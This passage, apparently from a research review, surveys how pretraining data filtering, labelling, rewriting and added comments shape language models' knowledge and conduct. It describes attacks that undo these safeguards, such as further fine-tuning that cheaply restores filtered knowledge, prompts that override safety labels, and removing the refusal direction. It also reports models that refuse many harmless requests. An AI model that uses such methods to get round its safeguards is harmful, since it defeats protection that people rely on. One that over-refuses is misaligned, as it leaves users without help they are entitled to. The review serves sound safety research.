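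*g*/2 + (1 − *g*)*m*.

With *m* at 20%, guessing on 83% of the questions gives a rate of 45%, and guessing on 37% gives 31%. The gap between the ordinary and filtered models could therefore come from a difference in guessing rather than in values. After post-training, the two had the same MMLU accuracy (53%), which suggests they were about equally good at answering multiple-choice questions. Guessing can't produce the very low rates after good examples or the 73% after late bad ones, so the evidence for those effects is stronger.

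The order of the options can also affect the answer. The team asked every question in both orders and in four wordings, then averaged the results. Averaging cancels out a simple preference for the first option, but it also pulls the score towards 50%. The ordinary model had the strongest preference of this kind, which may have contributed to the gap.

A more basic objection is that a model's written choices may not predict its behaviour on real tasks. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, but their models were too small for long tasks with tools. They also trained only one model per condition.

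The documents seem to have taught the models how an AI behaves in one type of situation, rather than improving their character in general. Before post-training, the model trained on good examples scored lower than the ordinary one on psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. General personality traits, such as extraversion, hardly changed. Good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment when the team later trained the models on harmful data. The documents lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

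### Stories or plain descriptions?

Tice and colleagues also tried teaching good behaviour through fiction. One set of midtraining documents contained public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion. Another contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being referred to by a special symbol. Both worked much less well than the short, direct documents about AI in high-stakes situations.

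The stories differed from the direct documents in subject and amount of relevant text as well as format, so the result doesn't show that stories are a poor way to teach conduct. The direct documents described situations like those in the test, while the stories mostly didn't. In long stories, many tokens also go to scenery and other characters.

Anthropic reports better results with fiction. Training on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, along with documents about the written principles for its Claude models, improved behaviour in tests that did not resemble the training text. The company's models are presumably far more capable than one with 6.9 billion parameters, and may be better at drawing a general lesson from a story. But the improvement came from the stories and documents together, so it is unclear how much the stories contributed.

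### Tutorials, question-and-answer forums and format alone

Much less is known about formats that don't centre on characters. Giving tutorials more weight improves some benchmark scores, and removing books or web text reduces toxic output, but neither result shows how tutorials or helpful forum threads affect an assistant's conduct. Johnson and colleagues left Dolma's question-and-answer source out of their sample. Vetter and colleagues balanced their pages by topic, not format, so they can't tell whether tutorials activate the misalignment features less often than blogs do.

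The forum experiments described earlier don't separate the effects of form and subject either. Li and colleagues' 4chan posts differ from ordinary web text in subject, tone and format at once. Xing and colleagues traced harm to short posts, which suggests that form matters, but short posts also tend to cover different subjects from long ones.

*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) describes similar evidence about lists and questions from a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who trained an assistant on 100 harmless examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones inside the model. The attack success rate rose from under 20% to over 70%, and the most damaging examples were often lists, bullet points or questions. This is possibly because harmful instructions also tend to come as lists, so a model that learns to produce lists on request becomes more likely to produce dangerous ones.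 This experiment also involved fine-tuning, and the examples weren't chosen to differ in format alone.

No published experiment seems to have changed the format of pretraining text while keeping its topics fixed, then measured the model's behaviour. Hahm and colleagues described each character in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels, but they used all six in roughly equal numbers and didn't compare them. Wettig and colleagues trained a model with format weights alone, which would have changed the topics much less than the formats, but they didn't measure behaviour. Developers who raise the share of tutorials almost sixfold to improve a benchmark score may be making their assistants more helpful, more willing to explain dangerous things, or neither.

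## Does filtering work better against dangerous knowledge than against bad conduct?

A model that has never read the melting point of an obscure compound will probably get it wrong, because little else in the corpus determines the number. But it can assemble an insult from ordinary words and the many quarrels that survive filtering. Complying with a harmful request takes even less, because the model only has to do what it does for every other request. This is why O'Brien and colleagues expect the effects of filtering to last for knowledge but not for conduct.

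A rough count of information shows why the two might differ. Suppose a model can already write in 1,000 different manners. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, so a few examples might be enough. Now suppose that a subject consists of 10,000 independent facts, and that an ignorant model sees four equally likely answers to each. Supplying the facts takes

10,000 × log₂ 4 = 20,000 bits.

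Real facts aren't independent, though, so a model that knows general biology can work out some specialised biology. Only experiments can show how much it can work out.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining text. The researchers compared six ways of finding it, from matching a list of names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of the prohibited content. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write both the harmful and the harmless test documents.

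They scored every method except the name matching by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall *R* (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the smaller model. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

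Accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one at predicting code and prose and on MMLU, including its chemistry and biology questions. Mathematics results were noisier, rising at some filter thresholds and falling at others.

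The effect is modest, and the model already knew little about the subject. A good classifier score also doesn't guarantee a good filter. When the team added Sonnet as a second step, accuracy on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the machine-written test documents. They didn't test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

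### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on larger models than most academic groups can afford to train. Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a Llama model extracted from papers on sensitive biology, and keeps documents that contain fewer than two of them. In the second stage, a classifier checks the other documents and keeps those it labels harmless.

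The list alone caught 98% of the sensitive documents in the team's tests. But on the more varied of two test sets, only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive, so the second stage can keep a good deal of ordinary science from being filtered out. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the list flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter is the same in pretraining but uses both stages in midtraining, where it removed 4.96%. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and used their two stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions:

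| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. The filtered models fell to about that level when they evaluated each answer separately. They stayed above it on multiple choice, perhaps because they could still find clues by comparing the options.

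The team then trained the models further on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Their scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards added in post-training failed more than ten times sooner. Even training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of these safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. The same articles did not restore any of the removed knowledge in the filtered models.

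Stephen Casper, who worked on the study, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the models learned something from the further training, which the team stopped at 10,000 steps.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A page about greenhouse farming may contain one sentence about foodborne bacteria. A document filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed only the relevant words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

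They first labeled every token in a set of texts using a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that Vetter and colleagues used to find misalignment features. They selected about 600 features of a Google model that respond to medical content. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond very strongly. A token next to a medical one also counts if at least one feature responds at all, so the method can mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

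Labelling an entire corpus this way would be too expensive, so Rathi and Radford trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to imitate the labels. It reads the text in both directions, because words on either side may show whether "virus" refers to a disease or to software. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

In one version of the method, the language model receives the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them, while the other version replaces them with a placeholder. The filters tested removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens hurt the model's prediction of biology papers less than filtering whole documents did, because the harmless parts of each page stayed in training.

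To measure the effect at different sizes, they calculated a compute slowdown,

*S* = *C* / *C*′,

where *C* is the computing used to train the filtered model and *C*′ is the computing that an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, *S* was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with placeholders. After placeholder filtering, in other words, the model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter.

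Testing how well the models predict medical text favours this method, because the filter stops them from practising that task. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about the same on other subjects.

Models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions after token filtering than after document filtering. After the same refusal training, the placeholder model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

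Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations could separate medical text from other text, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. So a developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering carefully about another.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

The strongest evidence against lasting protection comes from protein models. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues. These models train on chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn by predicting the ones hidden from them. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein.

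The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter, which also removed similar proteins from other organisms, cut 4.8% of the entries. It barely changed the models' ability to predict non-viral proteins but reduced their ability to predict viral ones, and this reduction grew with model size.

The same pattern appeared when the team compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the correlation by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the improvement was almost identical with and without filtering. The effect varied a good deal between virus families, with one family accounting for about three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences.

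Further training on the removed data then restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. The largest model was the most expensive to retrain, at $47 to $79 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the data because most protein sequences are already public.

This seems to contradict Deep Ignorance, but the two attacks were about the same size. By the usual estimate of 6*MN* operations, O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took

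6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations.

The largest protein model needed between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10^19 to recover, so the language models might also have recovered if the team had continued a little longer. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one Deep Ignorance attack at about $50.

Recovery can look much faster still. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus, measured in tokens, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the rest. The model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. That is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little text to teach a model medicine. The model probably learned the style and vocabulary of medical journals, which let it use medical knowledge it had picked up from the remaining four fifths. A model's loss on articles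 can therefore recover well before its ability to answer hard questions, which is what Deep Ignorance measured.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger treatment. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. Restoring the loss then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone and nine times as many as after token filtering. That is still only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining tokens. General text prediction hardly changed, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions.

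Studies have found different trends as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models recovered with retraining equal to a smaller fraction of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger fraction. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering stayed about the same from 113 million parameters to a billion. None of these trends is a safe basis for predicting how a model hundreds of times larger would behave.

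Document filtering may not be much harder to undo than a good method applied after pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much further training as undoing RMU, a technique that disrupts a finished model's representation of a subject. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much as undoing RMU. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, but this may depend on the subject, the test and the method it is compared with.

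### Knowledge from outside the model

An attacker can supply a missing fact in the prompt as well as through further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appear in the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defenses worked when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

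In 2025 the team thought this weakness mattered less than it might seem, because anyone who can find the right text can read it without a model. O'Brien (2026), who led the work, has changed his mind. He points out that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. A model that can carry out long tasks using the information can be useful even to people who already have it. He now worries that the original paper painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

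Some developers rely on filtering to some extent. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes filtering harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the pretraining text. O'Brien also mentions that the Chinese company Moonshot said it had filtered data to limit its Kimi model's hacking ability. He thinks the results on the company's private benchmarks look weak.

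Readers of O'Brien's posts raised a different objection, that a capable model could work out the missing facts from general science. A developer can't simply remove the reasoning this requires, because the same reasoning makes the model useful elsewhere. The protein results give some evidence on both sides. Removing particular virus families from the training data did little harm to predictions about other families, which suggests that the models relied on examples from each family and transferred little between them. But training on permitted data alone restored part of the lost skill at predicting the effects of mutations. Neither result involves a model that reasons in words, and this protection will presumably weaken as models get better at reasoning.

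Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because a company that wants one model with advanced virology and another without it has to train twice. The post describes an alternative in which only a removable part of the network learns from each sensitive subject. Deleting that part worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Anthropic warns that both methods may fail for dangerous abilities that are closely entangled with general knowledge.

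### How well the hypothesis holds

The evidence mostly fits the idea that filtering works less well against bad conduct. O'Brien and colleagues compared two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants from *Safety Pretraining*, one of which was trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After about 1,200 steps of training on harmful answers, the filtered assistant was only slightly more resistant than the other. When the team instead put examples of harmful compliance in the prompt, the filtered assistant was clearly more vulnerable. The 4chan experiment also fits, as does the finding that removing text about AI lost most of its benefit after post-training.

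The hypothesis is about how long the protection lasts. Filtering can still change conduct in the short run, as Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters did in base models.

For knowledge, Deep Ignorance fits the hypothesis and the protein study doesn't, at least if "lasting" means that an attacker with a small budget can't undo the filter. The fast recovery that Glarou and Jaggi found also counts against the hypothesis, though less clearly if the model mostly learned a style. All three results fit a narrower hypothesis, that filtering protects for as long as the missing information is hard to get, because an attacker has to supply it. Filtering out protein sequences that are in public databases therefore gives hardly any protection.

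For specialised text, the data could cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. They also say that nobody understands well how the quality of such a collection affects an attack, so a cheap, careless one might work almost as well. An attacker doesn't have to write anything if the filtered documents are still on the public web.

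No one has fairly compared filtering against dangerous knowledge with filtering against bad conduct. The conduct models were a quarter of the size of the Deep Ignorance models, and different teams filtered different shares of different corpora. The attacks on the conduct models were also much shorter, which, if anything, strengthens the case that bad conduct is easier to restore than dangerous knowledge.

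Many safety tests mix knowledge with conduct. O'Brien and colleagues graded replies to harmful requests on both whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer was correct and specific. A model that has lost the relevant knowledge may agree to every request and still give useless instructions. A test that counts only refusals would rate this model as unsafe, while a test that counts only useful answers would not detect that it never refuses until someone gave it the missing text.

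## Is it better to rewrite or label harmful text than to delete it?

Rewriting or labelling harmful text is probably better than deleting it when the goal is to improve a model's conduct. In small models, labelling the text or rewriting it with an explanation has usually reduced harmful output more than deletion has, and in one experiment deletion alone made a model slightly less safe. Deletion still makes more sense for dangerous knowledge and personal data, because the alternatives keep the information, sometimes by design.

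### Labelling every sentence

Most of this work goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The classifier Detoxify scored each sentence for toxicity, and the team put a "good" label before sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" label before the rest. The labels are just extra tokens, so the model learns in the usual way, by minimising

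−log *p*(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ),

where *x*ᵢ is a sentence and *c*ᵢ is its label. To get harmless text from the finished model, the user starts with the "good" label and lets the model continue. This method is called conditional training. Earlier researchers had put one label on each document, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked much better.

They compared it with ordinary filtering. If *R*(*x*ᵢ) is a sentence's score, with higher meaning less toxic, the filtered model's penalty for a document is

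−log *p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) if the average of the *R*(*x*ᵢ) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The model therefore learns nothing from a document below the threshold. The filtered model made several passes over the remaining documents so that both models trained on the same number of tokens.

Without a prompt, an ordinarily trained model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.0141, where 1 is the maximum. Conditional training cut this to 0.0011. Filtering came second, but the filtered model was worse at predicting the last word of a story passage, while the conditional model did slightly better than the ordinary one. The team also tried to stop models from revealing personal information and from writing poorly styled Python code. Filtering produced the best code style, but on both tasks filtering moved the model's output further from that of the much larger GPT-3 than any other method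 did.

In a further test, another language model wrote prompts over ten rounds to draw out toxic text. Conditional training and filtering both made models much more resistant to these prompts than ordinary training did, but the attacks were still getting more effective in the last round. Conditional training also made the model's output somewhat less varied.

A label can help reduce toxic output without describing harm. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents labeled with their source. Prompting these models with Wikipedia's web address reduced the toxicity of their output more than it did for a model trained without source labels.

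### One forum post, three treatments

Suppose someone posts this on a town's forum: "Forty Ruritanian families moved into the old mill in March. They're all thieves, every one of them."

| Treatment | What goes into the corpus | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Nothing | Nothing from this post, though it may learn the same prejudice from posts that the filter missed |
| Labelled | The first sentence with a "good" label, the second with a "bad" label | The news, the insult, and that insults like this follow a "bad" label |
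| Rewritten | "In March, forty Ruritanian families moved into an old mill. Some people called them all thieves. That is a stereotype, and it is unfair because it blames a whole group for what a few people may have done." | The news, the existence of the prejudice and an argument against it, but not how an abusive post sounds |

The labelled version is the most useful for training a model to recognise abuse, because it keeps the original wording. But it also teaches the model to write abusive posts on request.

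Labels are only as good as the classifier that assigns them. Suppose that one in ten posts that start with this news continue with an insult. A model trained on unlabelled posts would then insult the families about 10% of the time. If the classifier catches nine insults in ten and raises no false alarms, insults make up

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

of the continuations labelled "good". Deleting every flagged insult would leave the same 1.1%, so missed insults do the same damage either way. False alarms matter less with labels. A filter that mistakes a harmless sentence for an insult removes it, while a labelled corpus still lets the model learn from it.

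### Combining the methods

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering, rewriting, refusals and tags in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe). On this strict scale, a page scores 1 for the word "damn" and 2 for a brief mention of politics or for mild medical advice without a disclaimer. Stereotypes score 3, slurs and conspiracy theories 4, and hate speech or instructions for crimes 5.

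The team scored the rest of the corpus with two models, a small classifier it had trained on the sample and a 7-billion-parameter model prompted to apply the same scale, and kept the higher score for each page. Together, the two models flagged 95% of the test pages that GPT-4o-mini had given at least 1 point, while a standard profanity checker caught only 3%. But a quarter of the pages that deserved 3 or more got a lower score.

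The team left pages scoring 0 unchanged. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 as school lessons, podcasts or conversations between parent and child, instructing it to keep the ideas and explain why they are sensitive. This produced about 100 billion tokens of text. The Ruritanian post would probably score 3, so it would be rewritten.

Pages scoring 4 or 5 become refusals. If the post had also threatened the families, the corpus would instead contain an invented conversation in which someone asks for help making such a threat and gets a polite refusal with a reason. The team then turned these refusals into articles on ethics, which they call moral education, so that the training text would also include the same principles outside conversations.

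Finally, the team inserted a warning tag, a special token, at random positions in unsafe text. The tag makes up about 5% of the sequence and never appears in safe text, so the model learns to predict it when a passage is becoming harmful.

A search method called SafeBeam uses these predictions as the model writes. It keeps several drafts of the reply and tries different next tokens for each. It then checks the probability the model assigns to the warning tag coming next in each extended draft, discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most fluent of the rest. It discards half even if all the drafts are harmless. If they are all harmful, it still continues with drafts from the half with lower probabilities.

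### What each step contributed

All the models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards almost none of them complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared after the team trained them briefly on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but still weaken refusals. The table gives the attack success rate on four public sets of harmful requests after this extra training:

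| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | Not given |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning tags, using SafeBeam | 8.4% | Not given |

Filtering alone raised the attack success rate by 5 points. Adding rewritten text then lowered it by about 10 points, adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral education lowered it by a further 5. According to the paper, moral education brought the largest gain, but its gain was the smallest of these three. Tags and SafeBeam together lowered the rate by almost 12 more points. When the team added tags only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%.

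Maini and colleagues say filtering failed because a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. This resembles the argument that toxic text in pretraining makes later correction easier. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found something similar before any instruction tuning. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four they compared. The two studies share many researchers and the same data, so the second isn't an independent replication.

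The result also applies only to a very strict filter. Keeping only pages that scored 0 deleted mild swearing and passing remarks about religion along with hate speech. That didn't help, but a filter that removed only pages scoring 4 or 5 might have done better.

It is also unclear whether filtering contributed to the final result, because each step builds on the one before and the team didn't report adding the refusals and moral education to unfiltered web text. The refusals resemble both the instruction tuning and the test, so they may have worked only as additional refusal training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about well-behaved AI worked just as well when other text about AI was left in.

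### Keeping the page and adding a comment

A developer can also leave a harmful page intact and add a comment to it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of text, some of it with short first-person comments added. The team wrote a set of principles, and a language model used them to comment on each document up to that point. In the Ruritanian post, the comment might object to blaming a whole group. The team added comments to every page that scored 3 or more on Maini and colleagues' scale, and to an equal amount of harmless text.

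All the models trained with comments resisted attacks better than both a model trained on the ordinary corpus and one that never learned to predict the harmful pages. The model trained with comments throughout pretraining also chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, an improvement that filtering did not produce.

A smaller experiment tested whether learning to predict the harmful pages mattered. The model read the pages and learned to write the comments, but it didn't learn to predict the pages' text. It followed the written principles hardly better than an ordinary model. This gives some support to the idea that a model benefits from learning harmful text together with a response to it, though the experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and only 100 billion tokens.

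In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues use a much shorter comment. After each segment of text, a small classifier adds a label marking the segment as safe or giving the kind of harm it contains. If the segment is unsafe, the end-of-document token is added too. Fine-tuning repeats this pattern in the assistant's replies, so the model learns to check what it has just written and stop if it is harmful. These labels follow the text and classify it, whereas Korbak and colleagues put theirs before the text to guide what the model writes.

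### Computing and errors

Rewriting is expensive for a small model. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token, so producing 100 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B takes

2 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 1.6 × 10^21

operations, not counting the reading of the original pages. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, as Sam and colleagues did, takes about 6.1 × 10^21, so the rewriting adds roughly a quarter. Scoring all 600 billion tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model would take 8.4 × 10^21, more than the training itself.

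For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, rewriting would add less than 1% and scoring about 3%. Korbak and colleagues also respond to concerns about the extra computing, noting that the classifier can be much smaller than the model it helps to train and citing good results from labelling only part of the corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that comments add about 0.55% more tokens, and argues that the extra computing is acceptable because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of web text.

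Scoring errors are harder to dismiss. When Maini and colleagues tested scoring models, Llama 3.1 8B gave 4 points to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. A smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets 3 points for "illegal activity". The team chose neither model for scoring, but the combination it settled on also flagged many safe pages. A pipeline that rewrites flagged pages would turn harmless ones into lessons about their supposed dangers.

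The rewriting model makes mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, it turns the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The excerpt in the paper explains that lynching was connected to racism, but it leaves out the town, the year and the number of victims. It also says the people were hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

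Results are mixed on whether rewriting preserves facts. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, adding rewritten pages lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 34.6% to 33.0%. In Sam and colleagues' follow-up, the model trained on safe text alone scored 6.0%, while the model also trained on rewritten pages, refusals and the other additions from the start scored 12.7%. The follow-up's scores are so much lower that the two teams probably ran the test differently.

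Rewriting also makes the corpus more uniform. Maini and colleagues used a dozen prompts to vary the style, but one model wrote all the results, and most of the prompts were for text suited to middle school students. If much of a model's training text about war, racism or suicide sounds like a school lesson, the model may answer adults in the same tone. Neither team measured this.

### Refusing too much

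A model that has read millions of refusals may also refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 requests that sound harmful but aren't, and concluded that their method did not appear to make the model less helpful, but elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found a larger problem with the model that Maini and colleagues had released. The model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 14–17% for the paper's own models of the same size. When the released model's base version went through the paper's post-training, that rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of the released model's safety therefore seems to have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

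SafeBeam can add to the problem, because it may cut off a harmless reply when the model predicts the warning tag. Sam and colleagues found that, under SafeBeam, models trained with tags from the start refused slightly more harmless requests than models that first saw tags later. They counter that the replies that got through were more often helpful, perhaps because these models had learned the tag's meaning more precisely. They also suggest replacing any cut-off reply with a standard refusal, which is more polite but no more helpful.

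### Who controls the labels?

Labels and tags make a model safer only while whoever runs it uses them as intended. A company that runs its own model can add the "good" label to every request and use SafeBeam for every reply. But anyone who downloads the model can use ordinary sampling instead of SafeBeam. If the model was built with conditional training, they can also ask for "bad" text, which it has learned to produce.

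Even without access to the model's parameters, a user may be able to override a label through the prompt. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a formula. If *f* is the kind of text the model thinks it is reading, it predicts the next token as

*p*(token | context) = Σ *p*(token | context, *f*) × *p*(*f* | context),

adding up over every kind *f*. Whoever writes the context can change the last term, so a few hostile sentences can persuade the model that it is in a hostile conversation. A label in the same stream of text competes with those sentences.

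Castillo and colleagues therefore built a model with a separate input for labels, which the text can't alter. They also replaced the two labels with 844 features found by a sparse autoencoder, because a developer who chooses a few labels in advance has to repeat pretraining to control anything else. Their 3-billion-parameter model was much better than two ordinary models of similar size at resisting prompts that an algorithm had tuned to undo its instructions. But these attacks changed only the prompt, and someone who has the model can also set the separate input.

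Comments in the training text don't need a switch, but some of their protection can also be easy to remove. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested changing the marker that introduces the assistant's replies and, separately, removing the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. Both changes destroyed the models' resistance to attacks, and the models trained with comments lost the most. The models' choices in moral dilemmas and on the written principles held up better.

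### When deletion is still the better choice

Maini and colleagues write that "Safety is not about censorship", but O'Brien and colleagues argue that specialised scientific knowledge is a different case. A model can refuse to help with a biological weapon without knowing how to make one. Rewriting could even be counterproductive, because the rewriting instructions are to retain as much information as possible. The rewritten text could still teach a dangerous technique clearly and accurately, even with a warning attached.

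The same is true of personal data. A rewritten page could safely explain why publishing someone's phone number is wrong, as long as the number itself were removed. A "bad" label would leave the number in the corpus for the model to memorise. Reflection filters such details out of Beam's pretraining text. It teaches safe behaviour separately, by training a second copy of the pretrained model on safety data and transferring what that copy learned to the final model.

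## Do the effects of the corpus survive later training?

Developers post-train almost every language model that people use, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it again. A change to the corpus is therefore worth making only if its effect lasts through later training, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Earlier results are mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* cites research in which models resisted further training and drifted back towards their pretraining behaviour, but in its own experiment most of the benefit of removing text about AI disappeared after post-training. Fine-tuning on harmless pictures also removed most of the advantage of an image generator trained on filtered data.

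### A difference that ordinary tests miss

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained Olmo 2 model with one billion parameters, which had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on text from a different source for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. The sources were educational web text, web text selected by the DCLM pipeline, mathematical web pages, machine-written lessons, writing about how AI systems should behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

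All six copies then had the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, followed by the same round of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 60,000 pairs of replies. The DPO round rewarded helpfulness and didn't target safety.

After instruction tuning, the copies looked alike. Averaged over three public sets of harmful requests, the web-text copy refused 89.5% and the safety-text copy 88.2%. To measure what DPO did next, Lu and colleagues defined refusal erosion as the drop in a copy's refusal rate *R*:

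*E* = *R*(after instruction tuning) − *R*(after DPO).

The protection that a source *c* gives is the erosion it prevents, compared with web text:

*P*(*c*) = *E*(web text) − *E*(*c*).

The table gives the results in percentage points:

| Harmful requests | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
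| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

On average, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy, so the safety text prevented about a quarter of the loss (8.2 points). The safety-text copy refused slightly fewer requests than the web-text copy before DPO but more afterward, about 64% against 57%, so comparing the two before DPO would not have shown its advantage.

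The pattern also appeared when the team replaced DPO with trial-and-error training on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The two copies learned the task equally well, but the web-text copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text copy lost 6.1. In a second family of models, Pythia, the web-text copy lost 25.3 points after DPO and the safety-text copy lost 10.5.

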